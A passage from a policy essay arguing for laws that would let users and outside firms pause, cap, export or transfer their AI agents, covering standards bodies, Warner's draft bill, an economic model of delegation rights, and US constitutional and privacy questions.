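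The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common standard for signing in to one service with an account from another, has come closest. In June 2026 one of its working groups approved two drafts (OpenID Foundation, 2026). One covers actions that somebody has to approve before the rules can allow them, and the other applies such checks to MCP requests. A finished version might let the teacher's provider hold any purchase above £150 until her firm approved it. But these are early drafts, and the foundation's separate group on AI agents isn't allowed to write protocols itself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, that group's white paper (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues), lists several unsolved problems that the teacher would recognise, including "consent fatigue" and authority that has to last while an agent works unattended.

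NIST began an initiative on agents in February 2026. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promises research, guidelines and support for industry-led standards, but places no duty on anyone. NIST's listening sessions sought views from financial services, health care and education, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry effort, is writing a delegation standard for agents that work across different businesses.

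*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, points to more than 1,400 AI-related standards and finds that companies are unsure which to follow. That problem looks manageable for agents, since A2A absorbed a competing IBM protocol within months and is now hosted by the same foundation as MCP.

The bigger problem is who takes part. All 49 members that the Agentic AI Foundation announced at its launch were companies, and several of them run the assistants that the monitoring firm would control. Employers got a way to restrict their staff's assistants because employers are large customers. Voluntary work could supply most of the engineering for a control interface. For example, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (January 2025) already showed how to extend existing sign-in standards so that an agent's credentials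 record whom it acts for. But voluntary work is much less likely to make a provider accept a stranger's instruction to stop its own agent.

### Other ways to protect the user

A cheaper law could require each provider to offer its own users a pause and a monthly cap, with no access for outsiders. For children's safety, ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, likewise favours parental controls inside the product, backed by standards that the industry agrees for itself, because families differ and parents can adjust a tool more easily than a law. A law requiring providers to offer these controls would open no new route for thieves, and it would fill a gap in Warner's bill, which lets outsiders use only the controls that users already have. The provider's cap would work while the teacher slept, but she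 could not use the pause button until she woke up.

ITIF also wants Congress to require phones and computers to offer a "child flag" that parents set once and that apps must check. A similar switch could signal to every assistant on a device that the owner wants agents paused. This would still be a mandate, but it would apply to Apple and Google as well as the AI companies. Many agents run on the provider's servers, so the switch would work only if each provider obeyed it. Google would also control a switch that affects its competitors.

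For spending limits alone, the bank is the best alternative, but it can't stop an email or move a conversation history.

Competition authorities can act without new legislation, as Germany's did when it ruled against the banks' terms on PINs. But such a case usually begins after the harm is done and takes years, and the authority has to show that the company has enough market power for its refusal to matter. A provider that never built a pause function would probably have broken no competition rule. British law has a more useful tool, the market investigation, which lets the Competition and Markets Authority impose remedies on a whole market without finding that anyone broke the law. The authority used one to make the nine banks build their common interface, so the tool is closer to a mandate than to a lawsuit.

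### The delegation-rights model

Bargaining between companies might also produce access without a law, but Zhang and Xu use an economic model to show why it may produce too little. They modeled an agent working inside a shop or social network, but the model also applies if the AI provider replaces the shop or social network and the monitoring firm replaces the agent maker.

Three parties each invest before they negotiate. The user spends effort on setting up and supervising the agent (u), the agent maker adapts its software to the platform (a), and the platform spends on infrastructure and security (p). If they cooperate, they produce

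V = B × u^α × a^β × p^γ

where B sets the scale and the exponents, which add up to less than one, measure how much each party's contribution matters. The agent also creates risks for the platform and for other people, such as fraud and leaked data, with an expected cost of

K = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁a)

where ρ₀ is the starting risk and ρ₁ measures how far the agent maker's spending reduces it.

The parties then divide V − K by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that pays each party the average of what it adds, over every order in which the parties could join. The rule on access enters through one term, v, which is what the user and the agent maker could achieve if the platform refused to cooperate. If the platform controls access, v is zero. If the user controls it,

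v = λ × B × u^α × a^β

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the two can manage on their own. For any given investments, the user and the agent maker each gain one-sixth of v, and the platform loses one-third.

When v is zero, OpenAI could shut out a monitoring firm that has spent a year building software for ChatGPT, or demand most of its profit. Economists call this hold-up, and firms that expect it build less. The teacher would also put less effort into setting up a service she might lose. When the user controls access, both invest more, but the firm doesn't bear all the harm its mistakes cause. A leak would also harm the people in the teacher's inbox, so the firm spends too little on preventing one.

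Under certified delegation, the platform must accept an agent whose risk K is at or below a published limit and may refuse any agent above it. Zhang and Xu simulated all three arrangements and compared them with an ideal in which everyone invests the right amount.

| Who controls access | Agent maker's investment (ideal: 1.89) | Welfare lost, as published | Welfare lost, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
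| Platform | 1.01 | 19.5% | About 21% |
| User | 1.08 | 17.5% | About 20% |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 9.5% | About 12% |

These figures are illustrative, since Zhang and Xu chose the inputs to show the mechanism and took none of them from a real market. The published results also don't quite fit the model. In the ideal case, output is 12.39 and welfare is 10.90, but the investments listed beside them would cost about 5.9 under the paper's own formula, leaving welfare of only about 6.5. The last column puts the published investments back into the formulas. The resulting losses are larger but come in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the sizes. Certified delegation also beat both alternatives in 13 of the 14 variations that Zhang and Xu tried.

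The model supports arguments about competition more strongly than arguments about safety. In its shopping example, extra investment accounts for about 75 times as much of the gain as lower risk does. The model also uses a single number for spending on useful features and on safety, so it can't separate them.

The limit is also hard to set. Certified delegation came out ahead over only about 17% of the range of limits tested. The best limit was so strict that agent makers wouldn't have met it without help, such as lower access fees or a subsidy. A regulator that set the wrong limit could end up with either unsafe firms or no firms at all.

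λ matters most for a pause. A shopping agent that a platform has shut out may still be able to fill in the ordinary web page, so λ is above zero. No outside firm can stop an agent on OpenAI's servers without OpenAI's help, so for a pause both λ and v are close to zero. A law would therefore have to require providers to build the control, because only forbidding them to turn firms away would change very little.

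### Who must open up, and to whom

The threshold of 50 million customers in Warner's draft suits a law about market power, but the danger that a pause control addresses depends more on what the agent can do than on the provider's size. An agent with 200,000 users can empty a bank account as quickly as ChatGPT's can, and its users may know less about the company behind it. A statute could require a pause control and a spending limit from any provider whose agents can make payments, send messages or delete data. It could require export and transfer interfaces only from the largest providers, counting people with free accounts toward their size.

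Defining the duty by what an agent can do would also avoid a problem ITIF finds in many chatbot bills, whose definitions cover customer-service bots and Siri as well as the AI companions that worried the drafters. Small providers would need ready-made software to comply cheaply, which is a reason to have a common standard.

Gardner and Inserra object to the vetting in Sammy's Law, which would make safety firms pay for an independent audit when they register and another every year, and would restrict where they may keep data. They expect these rules to deter firms from entering a market that doesn't exist yet. The requirements could instead depend on what a firm is permitted to do. A firm that can only pause agents and lower limits would need to prove its identity and its security, while a firm that reads conversations should face the full audit. Warner's draft leaves room for this, because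 it lets the FTC set special terms for particular commercial settings.

Zhang and Xu compare three possible certifiers. Platforms know their own systems best but may use safety rules to keep competitors out. Governments are more neutral but may update their rules too slowly. Independent auditors under public supervision look best when the platform competes with the companies seeking access, as an AI provider often would.

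Warner's draft takes that route, but its independence rule applies to each company separately, so three large AI providers could each supply a third of a certifier's income. A cap on the providers' combined share would prevent this.

Other AI providers have a good reason to receive a customer's history but little reason to pause her agent, so a statute could admit them for export and transfer only. It is harder to decide whether to admit Google, because it could combine that history with so much other data. A compromise would let the largest companies receive data only if they send the same kinds of data in the same format, and would ban them from using imported histories for advertising.

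### Fees, deadlines and refusals

The right terms differ from one control to the next.

| Control | Fee | Deadline | When the provider may hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | None | Seconds, measured to the agent's last action | Only on evidence that someone has stolen the firm's credentials |
| Lower spending limit | None | Before the next payment | The same |
| Export | None for a copy, and a charge based on cost for a continuous feed | A day or two for the first copy | For a short fixed time, while it confirms the request with the user |
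| Transfer | None for the user | A few days | While the user's identity is in doubt, but not over an unpaid bill |

Requests to stop an agent should be free, so that a firm doesn't have to weigh the price before making one. A modest charge for a continuous feed of the agent's activity, however, might give providers a reason to maintain it. PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, made all access free, and banks responded with poor interfaces. The charge could stay small if the provider sent an alert for each action, because the firm would no longer have to keep checking for new activity.

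The law would need to set a deadline for transfers, given the finding that phone prices fell only where operators had to move a number within five days. It would also have to define a complete transfer, or a provider could meet the deadline by transferring only half the data.

Warner's draft lets a platform lock a firm out while the firm fixes a security fault. If a monitoring firm stored conversations carelessly, locking it out entirely would leave thousands of agents unwatched, even though the fault has nothing to do with the firm's ability to pause them. The provider could instead stop exporting conversations to the firm and still let it pause agents.

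Zhang and Xu would also require logged technical reasons for every refusal, a time limit on emergency suspensions, and a route to appeal. Warner's draft judges appeals by much the same test that American courts apply to decisions by government agencies, which favours whoever made the decision. If a firm already holds a certificate, the provider should have to prove that the danger is real.

A statute could give each of the four controls its own start date, so that the short commands come first and the transfer, which depends on other companies, comes last. Sammy's Law would allow 30 days after official guidance, which Gardner and Inserra think is too little time to build even one interface safely. Parliament or Congress should write the start dates into the law, to avoid the kind of delay that has held up Australia's action powers.

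### Standards that keep changing

A single standard helped in the UK, but agents change faster than bank transfers. New versions of the Model Context Protocol are now planned every six months, with the next two due in March and September 2027. Its designers added an experimental feature for background jobs in November 2025, and by July 2026 they had changed it so much that early users had to rewrite their software. A regulation based on the November version would have required every provider to use a design that had since been abandoned.

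This is a good reason to keep formats out of the statute, but a weaker reason to wait. "Stop this agent" means the same thing whatever format carries the command. The law could specify the result, for example that no new action leaves the provider's servers more than a set number of seconds after the command arrives, and leave the format to a standards body.

MCP already has suitable rules for extending and changing the protocol. Companies can add optional extensions that develop separately from the main protocol, and major changes to the protocol can't become final until a matching test exists. Its maintainers must also announce the removal of a feature at least 12 months in advance, which would give a regulator time to react.

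Legislators could also use the threat of a mandate to speed up work on voluntary standards. They might give the industry a year to publish an extension for outside control, and have a public body write one if it didn't. Warner's draft would similarly require NIST to identify suitable open protocols and write model standards if it found none. But the draft allows 180 days, and MCP starts planning each regular version eight months ahead, so a new control could not go through MCP's normal process in time.

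The draft also defines an open protocol as one that governs how large platforms exchange data with each other. On a strict reading, that leaves out a connection between a large platform and a small monitoring firm, which is the connection the teacher needs. Goodman accepts that some of the bill's requirements go beyond what the technology can currently do, but doesn't think this is a decisive flaw as long as the government has the capacity to push the technology forward.

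### Speech and privacy claims in the United States

An American provider would probably argue that a mandate violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. Goodman reads *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) as a strong signal from the Supreme Court that the Constitution protects social media platforms' choices about which posts to show. She thinks the focus on commerce in Warner's draft avoids the most serious of these arguments. But the draft also covers messaging, social media and AI services, where a company can more easily claim that its product is speech.

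Thayer (2026) reads the same case more narrowly in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank that favours child-safety rules. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts and did not address feeds that respond only to what users do, which Thayer compares to a chatbot answering a prompt. He also cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early ruling in which a single trial judge was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output was speech.

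Thayer expects courts to apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral rules, which means a law survives if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. Some of his argument depends on parents' authority over children, so that part wouldn't support a mandate for adults.

A pause or a spending limit should pass that test fairly easily, because each carries out the user's wish and doesn't require the provider to express anything. Letting her export her own messages also looks safe. Exporting the provider's conclusions about her is riskier, because the provider wrote them and could call their release compelled speech. Leaving them out would weaken the speech claim but give her next assistant less information about her.

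A provider could also use privacy law as a defence, arguing that a live feed of a customer's conversations and incoming email amounts to interception. Warner's draft leaves every federal privacy statute in force, including the wiretapping statute, and overrides state law only where the two conflict. Federal law generally allows interception if one party to the communication consents, but some states, including California, require everyone's consent. A feed that listed the agent's actions without the text of any messages would avoid most of this dispute.

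### A regulator that can do the work

Under the draft, the FTC would have to run the register, settle disputes, write the main regulations within a year in coordination with three financial regulators, and then regularly assess whether everyone complied. The draft sets aside no money for this work, although Congress usually funds agencies through separate bills. A mandate could raise the money by charging the largest AI providers, as the UK charged its nine largest banks.

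Money wouldn't resolve Goodman's concern about the FTC's independence now that the president can fire its commissioners. Gardner and Inserra worry that an agency able to keep safety firms off the market could press them to watch for particular opinions. A statute could reduce that danger by registering any certified firm automatically and letting a court, rather than the FTC, review refusals. Under Warner's draft, though, the FTC also chooses the certifiers, so a determined administration could still influence which firms get certified.

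Users would depend less on the agency if the law also let them sue a provider that ignored a valid pause.
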